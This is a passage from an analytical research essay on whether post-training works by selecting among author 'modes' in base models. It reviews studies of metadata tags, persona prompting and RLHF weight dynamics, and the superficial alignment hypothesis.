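Developers could also label each piece of training text by quality, so that the model doesn't have to infer it. Chen and colleagues suggested doing this for code and then prompting the model for high-quality code. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tried a similar method with small models of 124 million parameters. They used a program to score each sentence or line of the training data, and put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it.

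The tags worked well for the qualities they marked. When the model wrote after a "good" tag, its text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for an ordinary model. For Python code, the tag reflected how well the code followed PEP8, a layout and style guide, not whether the program worked. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), confirms that the model was also given the "good" tag on the HumanEval test, but it still solved fewer problems than a model trained without tags, with either 10 or 100 attempts per problem.

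Asking for tidy code therefore didn't produce correct code. This is some evidence against the strong version of the argument, in which prompting for one sign of a competent author should also produce the others. But these models may have been too small to learn the connection between tidy and correct code, and a tag on a single line gives little information about the author.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, labelled text by its source. During the first 90% of training, each document followed the address of the website it came from, and for the last 10% they left the addresses out. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained in this way averaged 56.7% on ten tests, against 55.7% for ordinary training. Gao and colleagues then put addresses in front of the test questions. On the following tests the model received no worked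 examples:

| Address before the question | ARC-Easy (science) | ARC-Challenge (harder science) | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| 4chan, an anonymous forum | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| Fact Monster, a trivia site | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

Asking for a good source raised accuracy on all four tests, and asking for a disreputable one lowered it. Each test had 1,000 questions, so a score near 55% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the smaller differences could be due to chance. The 6.2-point gain on CommonsenseQA is less likely to be due to chance.

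It still isn't clear that the address conveyed skill. A trivia site differs from a forum in subject and format as well as reliability, and a model that expects a quiz may answer quiz questions better for that reason alone. When the prompts included five worked examples, addresses invented to suit each test raised the ten-test average by only 0.5 points, and they made almost no difference (0.1 points) for the model with ordinary training. The examples may have already supplied most of what the address did. That fits the middle version of the argument, in which the modes are formats and strategies, at least as well as the strong version. Comparing a reliable quiz site with an unreliable one would help to separate the two.

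The addresses don't have to mean anything to help during training. Gao and colleagues replaced them with random strings, one for each site, and the average score was again 56.7%. Apparently it was enough to mark which documents belonged together. Labels may even reduce what a model learns to infer without them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested this with artificial languages generated by formal grammars. With long prompts, models trained with labels inferred a text's hidden properties about as well as models trained without them. They did worse with short prompts, which give a base model the fewest clues about the author.

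### Truthful authors as a group

The strong version of the argument also depends on good traits carrying over from one subject to another. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) looked at whether truthfulness does. They propose that truthful authors share features such as a formal style, and that a model learns to represent these authors as a group.

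The first experiments used Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Training on true answers to some of the questions raised the share of truthful answers to the others from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% according to human judges. The questions shared no facts, so the model couldn't have learned the answers to the other questions from the training questions. Training on the same number of ordinary trivia questions didn't help.

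However, a model could get many TruthfulQA questions right by learning to answer "no", because many of them contain a false assumption. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthfulness rose only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers reduced it to 30.7%, so the evidence that untruthfulness carries over is stronger than the evidence that truthfulness does.

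Joshi and colleagues then trained small networks from scratch on equations written by imaginary agents. Each operator had a true and a false meaning. In one corpus, some agents usually used the true meaning of every operator, and others the false one. In another corpus, each agent was truthful about different operators. When shown an agent being truthful about three operators, a network trained on the first corpus predicted that the agent would be truthful about a fourth. A network trained on the second didn't do so reliably. Whether a model links one good trait to another therefore depends on whether those traits occur together in the authors in its corpus.

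Even when an equation came from an untruthful agent, a probe could recover the true answer from the network's activations 93% of the time, against 48% for the answer to an unrelated operation. So a network can compute the right answer and still give a wrong one because of who is supposed to be writing. But each equation named its agent, so the network didn't have to infer the agent from the writing, and the true answers were no harder to compute than the false ones. Skill is different because a correct proof usually takes more work than a careless one, and a network imitating a careless author may never do that work.

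Only Karvonen's result shows a network inferring skill from its input and playing better when that inference changes. The Codex experiment is the best evidence for a large model trained on text and code, but it could also reflect copied bugs. Most of the large drop on buggy-HumanEval comes from failure to repair the bugs, and the errors that Cheng and colleagues analysed look like copies. A clearer test for text would be to check the strong version's prediction about spelling mistakes on a current base model, with the mistakes only in a passage on an unrelated subject before the arithmetic problem. The prompt would then contain no arithmetic mistake to copy or repair, so a drop in accuracy would be much harder to explain without inferred skill.

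## Asking the model to be an expert

If a base model's accuracy depends on the author it imitates, telling it that the author is an expert should raise its score. The mixture formula gives an idea of how much. Take the earlier two-mode model, with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.2, whose competent mode has a weight of 0.3 before post-training and 0.95 afterwards. Suppose that a description of an expert is ten times as likely to precede competent text as careless text, and that the reverse holds for a description of an incompetent person. Pass@1 is then:

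| Model | No persona | Expert | Incompetent person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Post-trained | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The expert persona raises the base model's accuracy by 0.31 but the post-trained model's by only 0.03, because post-training has already moved most of the probability weight to competent authors. The incompetent persona lowers accuracy by similar amounts, 0.16 for the base model and 0.18 for the post-trained model. So if an expert persona doesn't help a post-trained model, that isn't evidence against mode selection, and it is evidence for mode selection only if the same persona helps the base model.

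Personas could have lopsided effects for other reasons. A model that already scores 98% on a test can lose far more points than it can gain. Post-trained models have also learned to follow instructions, so they may treat "You are a weak student" as a request for mistakes instead of a clue about who is writing.

### GPT-3 as a masterful translator

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tested two base models, the GPT-3 versions called Babbage and Curie, on translation from French to English. One of their prompts gave the French phrase and continued, "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:". Another had no persona and just put "French:" before the phrase and "English:" after it. They also tried to reproduce the results of OpenAI's original prompts. The scores are in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation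 overlaps with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Prompt | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's prompt, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's prompt, ten examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| "French:" and "English:", no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Masterful translator, no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

The masterful translator prompt scored 10.6 points higher than OpenAI's prompt without examples for Babbage, and 14.2 points higher for Curie. Compared with the two plain labels, it scored 3.0 points higher for Babbage and 0.4 lower for Curie, so most of the improvement didn't depend on mentioning an expert.

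Reynolds and McDonell noticed that when OpenAI's prompt failed, the model often hadn't tried to translate. It wrote another French sentence instead, or a row of underscores as if for a student to fill in. The labels and the masterful translator both prevent this, because they make almost any sensible continuation an English translation. This fits the middle version of the argument, in which the modes are formats and strategies. An otherwise identical prompt about a clumsy translator would have shown whether "masterful" and "flawlessly" helped.

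There is little other evidence from base models. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. Fifteen of them tested only OpenAI models, often without specifying which. The TruthfulQA paper did test base models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, with a persona called Professor Smith, but the review lists it among the studies that lacked a comparison without a persona.

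Gao and colleagues found something closer to the predicted pattern when they put website addresses before test questions. A trivia site's address raised their base model's score by an average of 3.5 points, while 4chan's lowered it by only 1.7. But the two sites may not be equally strong clues about skill.

### Expert roles after post-training

Almost all later work on personas used post-trained models. When an expert persona does not improve their answers, post-training may already have produced the gain the persona would have given, or the persona may never have had much effect. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing the same personas on a base model and its post-trained version, with questions in a format both can follow.

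Expert personas seemed to help in an early study, *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*. Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) gave MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions to ChatGPT and to Vicuna-13B, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations. They asked each model which answer it would choose if it were, for example, a high-school computer science expert. Vicuna did best as an expert in the question's subject, less well as an expert in a related subject and worst as an expert in an unrelated field. The differences were less clear in subjects where Vicuna scored close to chance, as the strong version predicts for problems that even the best persona can't solve.

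However, this order doesn't show whether the right expert persona raised accuracy or the wrong one lowered it, because Salewski and colleagues used a persona in every prompt. Their neutral personas were "student", "average student", "person" and "average person", and a model playing an average person might answer like one. Even so, ChatGPT did about as well with these personas as it did as an expert in a related subject.

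Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, compared prompts that gave the model a role with a prompt that didn't. The 2024 revision covers nine instruction-tuned models, 2,410 MMLU questions and 162 roles, from lawyer to mother. No role significantly improved accuracy across the models, and some reduced it. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, were insensitive to every role. Roles that matched the subject did slightly better than others. Telling the model that it was talking to a person in the role also worked slightly better than telling it to be that person, which would be unexpected if accuracy depends on who seems to be writing.

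Accuracy rose significantly when Zheng and colleagues counted only the best of 162 roles for each question. One would expect this rise from noise, even if the roles revealed no hidden expertise. If a model guessed among four options and each role changed its guess at random, at least one of the 162 guesses would almost certainly be right. When the researchers tried to predict the best role in advance, their methods often did no better than picking one at random.

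Personas can change a model's answers without improving them. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" and found that the personas produced more variation for all seven models and all five datasets. Part of the extra variation may come from sensitivity to wording, because descriptions of different people differ more than paraphrases of one phrase do.

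In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave nine instruction-tuned models 21,575 questions from 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert personas improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. Llama 3.1 70B benefited most, improving on 37% of tasks with one type of expert and getting significantly worse on none. Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of tasks and improved on 11% when it played an expert in a very narrow subject.

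On average, only descriptions of experts tailored to the individual question produced significant gains, not general ones such as "expert in math". Another language model wrote the tailored descriptions after reading each question, so they could contain hints. For example, "You are an expert in elastic collisions" identifies the kind of physics problem. In one task, the model had to answer from a passage that contradicted real-world facts. For this task, Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave the model writing the descriptions a sample expert who applies information from a text "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which is practically an instruction for doing the task. Gains from such descriptions may have little to do with the supposed author's skill.

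### Names, colours and longer descriptions

Details with no bearing on a task can matter more than expertise. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also told the models that they had a certain name, such as Gustavo, or a favourite colour. Some of these details lowered scores by almost 30 percentage points. That figure overstates the typical effect, because the researchers scored each model by the worst of twelve names or six colours. Even if names only shifted scores randomly, with a standard deviation of one point, the worst of twelve would lower the score by about 1.6 points on average. But names and colours also lowered accuracy significantly in a regression across models and tasks, so choosing the worst case doesn't explain the whole loss.

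A favourite colour hardly suggests a careless author, so skill inference is an unlikely explanation. The extra sentence may distract the model or change the layout of its answer. The researchers extracted answers by pattern-matching, so a correct answer in an unexpected format could count as wrong. Any of these problems could also hide a small benefit from an expert persona.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) varied the length of the expert description. The paper calls a model without a persona prompt the "base model", but all six models it tested had been post-trained. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a minimal expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. This counts against a simple account of mode selection, in which a fuller description of an expert should help at least as much as a brief one.

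Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona pushes the model toward following instructions, which interferes with its recall of facts. In support of this, they found that personas lowered MMLU scores more in models that were more heavily optimised for following system prompts. Alternatively, the Assistant created by post-training may already be the model's most accurate persona, and asking for a different expert moves the model partly away from it. Comparing each persona prompt with an equally long prompt that describes no character would show how much of the loss comes from length alone.

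The results were different on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks that another language model scores out of ten. Long expert personas raised scores in five of eight categories: writing, roleplay, reasoning (by 0.40), science and technology (by 0.60), and extracting information from text (by 0.65). Scores fell by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for humanities and 0.10 for mathematics. Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to better format and tone, and the losses to poorer recall and logic. The scores only partly fit this explanation, because reasoning improved while mathematics declined. MT-Bench also has only ten questions per category, so one bad answer can lower a category's score by several tenths of a point.

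In one case, Mistral 7B had to find the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36. With a mathematics persona, it counted nine outcomes below 3, although there is only one. The expert persona didn't guarantee correct arithmetic, though the model might have answered differently on a second attempt.

Hu and colleagues also tested models trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. Every persona raised these models' scores in reasoning, coding and science, and an expert persona matched to the task did little or no better than a random one. The researchers conclude that extra context triggers the reasoning habits the models learned from R1. The gain would then come from a change in strategy rather than a change in which author the models imitate.

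Scoring different qualities separately helps show how much of an expert persona's effect is style. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, law and four other fields. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the answers on five-point scales without knowing which prompt had produced them. With a general instruction to be an expert, the average rating for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.82 and clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.72, while accuracy stayed at 4.05.

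When software chose a more specialised role for each question, the depth rating rose further, clarity fell further, and accuracy was slightly below the baseline. These roles also made the answers much longer, and automated judges tend to favour length, so part of the apparent depth may be verbosity. The roles did better on requests for advice and worse on requests for an explanation. One judge rated one model's answers without checking them against known solutions, but the ratings are better explained by a change in how the model writes than by a change in what it gets right.

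### Playing a weak student

Making post-trained models worse should be easier than making them better. Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, asked seven post-trained models to solve school mathematics problems as a strong student and as a weak one. They used 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of word problems, and averaged three runs. The last column gives the accuracy after each model had reviewed its answer and revised it to fit the weak student better:

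| Model | No persona | Strong student | Weak student | Weak student, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0 | 78.0 | 46.3 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6 | 94.0 | 79.3 | 49.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0 | 97.7 | 74.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7 | 78.7 | 75.0 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 90.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 97.0 | 79.3 | 74.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

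Before revision, the strong-student persona raised accuracy by an average of 0.7 points and the weak-student persona lowered it by 12.9. This is the predicted asymmetry, but five of the models scored above 90% without a persona and had little room to improve. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo are more informative because they had more than 20 points to gain. They gained 3.0 and 2.0 points respectively, which could be due to chance on a test of 100 questions.

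Asking a model to answer as a weak student did not reliably reduce its accuracy either. Senthil Kumar and colleagues write that most models lost less than 5%, but in their results this holds for only three of the seven. OpenAI o1 lost nothing, though its answers as the two students differed clearly in reasoning and confidence. It may have solved each problem in its hidden reasoning before writing the answer in a weak student's manner. o1 could therefore sound like a weak student without performing like one, whereas under the strong version, manner and skill should change together.

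The large losses are also doubtful evidence of a change of author, because the researchers asked for realistic mistakes. They also listed the student's difficulties in the prompt and told the model to label each mistake. When they had earlier tried a single sentence saying that the student was above or below average, the outputs were identical. In a sample answer, the weak student works out that Shawna is 9 and that her father is five times as old, but then gives his age as 44, which looks like a deliberate error at the end of a correct solution.

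Personas that don't call for mistakes have smaller effects. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave models personas at six levels of education, from uneducated to graduate level, and found that each step up added about 0.7 percentage points to accuracy, or 3.5 points over the whole range. That is far less than the 28.7 points Llama 3.1 8B lost when playing a weak student, although the tasks and most of the models were different.

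Child personas are a better example of a model performing poorly without being asked to. Salewski and colleagues had Vicuna play people of different ages in a game where it repeatedly chose between two options with unknown average payouts. Its earnings rose with the persona's age up to 20 but not between 20 and 60. The younger personas also explored more, as real children do in such games. Llama 2 70B showed the same effect of age on earnings. The models only had to output a 1 or a 2, so childish vocabulary can't explain the result.

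## How training shifts weight between modes

A persona prompt shifts a model's mode weights for one conversation, but a shift from training lasts because training changes the model's parameters. A simple mixture with a simple reward shows how much such a shift can improve accuracy.

### What reward does to a mixture

RLHF usually doesn't maximise reward alone. It also penalises the model for moving away from the model it started as, π₀. The quantity to maximise is

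average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over answers drawn from the new model π. It is zero when the two models agree, and β sets the price of moving apart. The best possible model is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Rewriting the objective in terms of π* turns it into β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is highest when π equals π*.

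*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that this is Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of the evidence. Training conditions the model on its answers being good, much as a prompt conditions it on earlier text. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a strong penalty makes this a modest update, while a weak one amounts to treating the evidence as certain. Without any penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the answers with the highest reward, so if there is only one such answer, the model always gives it.

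Now let the reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and write g for e^(1/β). Before rescaling, the reward multiplies the probability of every correct answer by g and leaves the wrong ones alone. A share aₘ of mode m's answers is correct, so the reward multiplies the mode's weight by

1 + aₘ(g − 1)

Accuracy inside the mode rises too, to

a′ₘ = g aₘ / (1 + aₘ(g − 1))

For the two-mode model from earlier, with g = 10 (β of about 0.43), the results are:

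| Mode | Weight before | Weight after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 0.300 | 0.557 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Careless | 0.700 | 0.443 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

Pass@1 rises from 0.38 to 0.86. With the new mode weights and the old accuracies, it would reach only 0.53, so mode selection accounts for about a third of the gain. The rest comes from filtering, which moves probability from wrong answers to right ones within each mode. This split assumes the weights change first. If the accuracies change first, selection accounts for only 14% of the gain.

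A stronger reward doesn't make selection dominant. As g grows without limit, pass@1 approaches 1, but the careless mode keeps a weight of 0.14/0.38, or about 0.37, because its correct answers receive the same reward as the competent mode's. In that limit, training produces a model that always answers correctly but still writes carelessly more than a third of the time.

### Why selection may matter more on new problems

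No real model behaves like that, because filtering requires recognising the right answer to each problem. The verifier does this during training, but on a new problem the model has to do it alone. Raising the probability of "42" on one training problem doesn't help with the next. A preference for the competent mode carries over much more easily, since the model can work carefully without knowing the answer in advance.

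If only the weights carry over to new problems, and each mode is as accurate on those as on the training problems, the model trained with g = 10 scores 0.86 on the training problems and 0.53 on new ones. Mode selection then accounts for the whole gain on new problems. Further training on fresh problems can raise accuracy more. Each round that removes all the wrong answers multiplies the odds of the competent mode by four, the ratio of the two modes' accuracies. Over three such rounds, its weight rises from 0.30 to 0.63, 0.87 and 0.96, and accuracy on new problems approaches the competent mode's 0.8.

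The real division won't be this sharp, because a model can also learn a general way of filtering, such as checking its arithmetic before it answers. That would improve a mode's accuracy on new problems too.

For selection to work, rewarding one answer has to make other answers in the same mode more likely. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, looked for this effect in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's correct solutions to competition mathematics problems. For each pair of solutions, they calculated how a small training step toward one would change the probability of the other. Solutions that used the same method reinforced each other much more than solutions that used different methods, which had little or negative effect on each other. But their theory concerns solutions to the same problem, so this doesn't establish that a preference for a method carries over to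 new problems.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows a preference carrying over in a purpose-built model. The researchers fine-tuned a small Gemma model to respond to multiple-choice science questions as either "Alice" or "Bob", with about equal probability. Each question was labelled A or B. Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers.

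The model soon answered as Alice every time. On held-out questions labelled A, its accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. On the same kind of question labelled B, accuracy fell from 40% to zero because the model had adopted Alice's habit of refusing them, even though it was able to answer them.

Those scores came from sampling at temperature zero, which exaggerates small differences between the two weights. In a preliminary run at temperature 1, accuracy on A doubled from 30% to 60%. The mixture formula predicts this doubling if Alice is right 60% of the time, Bob is never right, and Alice's weight rises from one half to one. Under those assumptions, selection accounts for the entire gain. But the setup was unusually favourable to selection, because the model's mode was clear from its first few words and the researchers had designed the modes to differ sharply. The experiment shows that reinforcement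 learning can work by selection alone, but not that it usually does.

### How fast a mode gains weight

Barzdukas and colleagues also worked out the dynamics for a mixture in which the modes are fixed and training changes only their weights. Under natural policy gradient, a form of gradient ascent that measures the size of a step by how much the output probabilities change, the weights follow

dwₘ/dt = wₘ(aₘ − ā)

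where ā is the mixture's current accuracy. A mode gains weight while it is more accurate than the average and loses weight otherwise. In the running example, the competent mode initially gains at a rate of 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.38) = 0.126. This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how a type spreads through a population when it reproduces faster than average. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derives the same link for reinforcement learning in general.

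In the solution, each weight at time t is proportional to its starting value times e^(aₘt). The odds of the competent mode therefore grow by a factor of e^(0.6t). Reaching a weight of 0.95 requires a factor of 44, which happens at t = 6.3. With 1/β in place of t, the same formula gives the best weights under a KL penalty when only the weights can change and the modes don't overlap. A small enough β gives one mode nearly all the weight. At β = 0.11, the competent mode's weight is 0.99.

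Huang and colleagues prove a similar result for strategies. A fixed KL penalty can't keep several strategies in use if the gap in reward between the best and the second best is large enough relative to β. Their result assumes that each strategy's reward is fixed. In the earlier calculation, the careless mode never fell below 0.37 because, with ideal filtering, it became more accurate during training and the gap closed. How far one mode takes over therefore depends on how well the model can filter.

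An accurate but rare mode may not take over. Suppose a mode has an accuracy of 0.9 and a weight of 0.001, and a single common mode has an accuracy of 0.38. Under natural policy gradient, the rare mode needs about 13 units of time to reach a weight of one half. Under ordinary gradient ascent, it needs about 970 units if the weights come from a softmax, in which each mode has a parameter and its weight is proportional to the exponential of that parameter. The parameter then changes at a rate of wₘ(aₘ − ā), so a rare mode's parameter barely moves because its weight wₘ is small.

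These equations also assume that training uses the exact average reward of every mode. DeepSeek's training sampled 16 answers per problem. In groups of that size, a mode with a weight of 0.001 appears in only 1.6% of groups, and its higher accuracy can't earn a reward in the rest. *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning* (2022) models natural policy gradient on a simple choice between actions as the replicator equation plus sampling noise, so a good mode can also lose weight by chance.

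Chance and starting frequency matter even more when two modes are equally accurate. Natural policy gradient keeps the ratio of their weights constant. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under ordinary gradient ascent, the ratio shifts steadily toward the mode that was more common at the start, provided at least one other mode is less accurate. A format can therefore become dominant because the base model already used it often, even if it is no better than the alternative. Real training updates parameters that all the modes share, so these rates are only a rough guide.

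### Demonstrations as evidence about the author

Supervised fine-tuning has no reward. It raises the probability of a demonstration y for a prompt x. In the mixture with softmax weights, the gradient on mode m's parameter is

P(m | x, y) − wₘ

This is the probability, by Bayes' rule, that the demonstration came from mode m, minus the mode's current weight. If the competent mode has weight 0.3 and a demonstration is ten times as likely under it as under the careless mode, the probability that the demonstration came from the competent mode is 0.81. Because 0.81 is higher than 0.3, fine-tuning on the demonstration increases the competent mode's weight.

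Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning leave the modes with different weights. If the modes are easy to tell apart, fine-tuning settles when each mode's weight matches its share of the demonstrations. In another experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a model on three named policies in the proportions 80%, 15% and 5%, and the model then used the most common one 78% of the time. Reinforcement learning instead favours whichever policy earns the most reward. When the researchers later rewarded correct answers to questions that, by design, only the rarest policy answered, that policy's share rose to 96%.

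On this account, a small set of demonstrations might be enough because they only have to provide evidence of the kind of author who has the knowledge the model will need, not contain that knowledge themselves. Changing the odds by a factor of 44 takes about 5.5 bits of information (log₂ 44), which six demonstrations could supply if each were twice as likely under the competent mode as under the alternatives. This calculation applies most directly to examples in a prompt. Fine-tuning also needs enough training steps to change the parameters.

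### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis, and it is close to the middle version of the argument from mixed authors. To test it, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 prompt-response pairs, three quarters of them from online communities such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow.

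Human raters judged the resulting model's answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons, and generally preferred them to those of a LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In tests on a smaller model, the quality and variety of the examples mattered, while adding more of the same did little. We would expect this if the examples serve to identify an author. But the raters judged answers to open-ended requests, so the study provides little evidence about whether fine-tuning can teach a model to solve harder problems.

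Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had the chat version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 prompts and checked how its base model ranked each token the chat version produced. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the exceptions were stylistic, such as "However" or "Thank", and the two models differed most near the start of an answer. This fits the mixture account, in which the opening words of an answer largely settle its mode.

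The two models may be less alike in practice than the percentages make them look, though. A 200-token solution would contain about 16 tokens that weren't among the base model's top three, and one of those could decide whether the solution is right. Lin and colleagues also gave base models a prompt with three carefully styled examples and found that it closed much of the gap with the fine-tuned versions. They, too, mainly scored the quality of open-ended answers.

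Tests with right and wrong answers support the hypothesis less. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and, separately, on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K. The first model solved 14.7% of GSM8K's test problems and the second 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, acting as a judge, preferred the LIMA model's answers to these problems 84.4% of the time and the other model's 0.24% of the time. A model can evidently sound like a good assistant without being good at arithmetic, which weakens Zhou and colleagues' argument from preferences.

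Worked solutions are also much better evidence of how to approach a mathematics problem, so the gap in accuracy doesn't by itself show that they taught new skills. The effect of adding more examples is harder to explain by mode selection. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set of 7,500, and accuracy followed a power law in the number of examples. If training only selected between a few existing modes, accuracy should have levelled off much sooner. But a model with very many modes, some hard to tell apart, might improve more gradually.

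*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defined superficial knowledge more narrowly, as what a base model can gain from changes to its final layer alone. Such changes were enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but they left a gap on GSM8K and TruthfulQA.

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 3,000 copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, added random noise to the parameters of each, kept the 50 that did best on training problems and combined their answers by vote. This scored 86.7% on GSM8K. Of that score, 19.0 percentage points came from problems the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 came from problems it had got wrong.

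Random noise contains no mathematics, and the training problems were used only to choose 50 copies out of 3,000, which takes about 363 bits of information. So most of the ability must already have been in the model, although the model had been through post-training before the experiment began. Voting also raises accuracy without any training, and probably accounts for part of the 12.3-point gain.

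*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines the hypothesis in terms of information, measured as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's parameters. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the parameters. The hypothesis is then that, for many difficult tasks, a short program is enough if it has access to a pre-trained model.

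The pre-trained models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K before any adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. This checkpoint predated the late training stage that added worked reasoning, so the result is good evidence that ordinary pre-training had already supplied most of the ability needed for these problems. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also reply to Raghavendra and colleagues that slow improvement doesn't refute the hypothesis, because a model can be easy to adapt to a fairly high score even if reaching its best score takes far more information.

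Their comparison of models before and after post-training is less one-sided. Before post-training, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. Afterwards, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. Post-training seems to have made existing ability easier to reach. But for SmolLM3, the best score achieved with any of their programs also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8%. Both models' post-training included GSM8K's training problems, which could explain some of each change.

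The new definition also counts more as superficial than the original hypothesis did, because it measures the length of a program but not how long it runs. A program that learned chess by playing millions of games against itself could be very short, yet nobody would call the result superficial. Similarly, a few thousand problems and a verifier take up little space, but a long run of reinforcement learning on them might produce abilities that the base model never had.

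## Experiments that watch one mode win

Researchers who study post-training seldom know exactly what their base model was trained on, so they have to guess its modes from its answers. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pre-training models of their own. These had 150 million or 1 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They learned from mathematical web pages and code, plus various mixtures of three collections of solved problems:

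| Collection | Form of the solutions | Model that wrote them | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | A Python function | GPT-3.5 | 12.3 million |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | Code between special tags | Mixtral-8x7B | 1.8 million |
| OpenMathInstruct2 | Ordinary mathematical prose | Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 14 million |

Each collection has features that a program can search for. For example, every TinyGSM solution is a function with the same name. A fair test of mode selection requires sorting answers by format without knowing which ones are right, and these features let Zhao and colleagues do that. They then ran RLVR on GSM8K's training questions and tracked the formats of the answers to the test questions.

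### One format takes over

A 150-million-parameter model pre-trained on all three collections at first answered in a mixture of formats. Within the first epoch (one pass through the training questions), almost all its answers were in the TinyGSM format, and accuracy rose most over the same period. Pass@64 fell slightly towards the end of training, perhaps because answers in the abandoned formats had occasionally solved problems that TinyGSM code didn't. With a KL penalty ten times as strong, the model still wrote some answers in prose. Pass@1 ended up about the same, and pass@64 held steady.

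A format could win even if it was less common at the start. In another run, the pre-training data included four passes over OpenMathInstruct1, and the model started with 62% of its answers in that format and 28% in TinyGSM's. TinyGSM's format still became the most common within the first epoch. Its answers were generally more accurate in models of this size, so the result agrees with the weight equations in the previous section.

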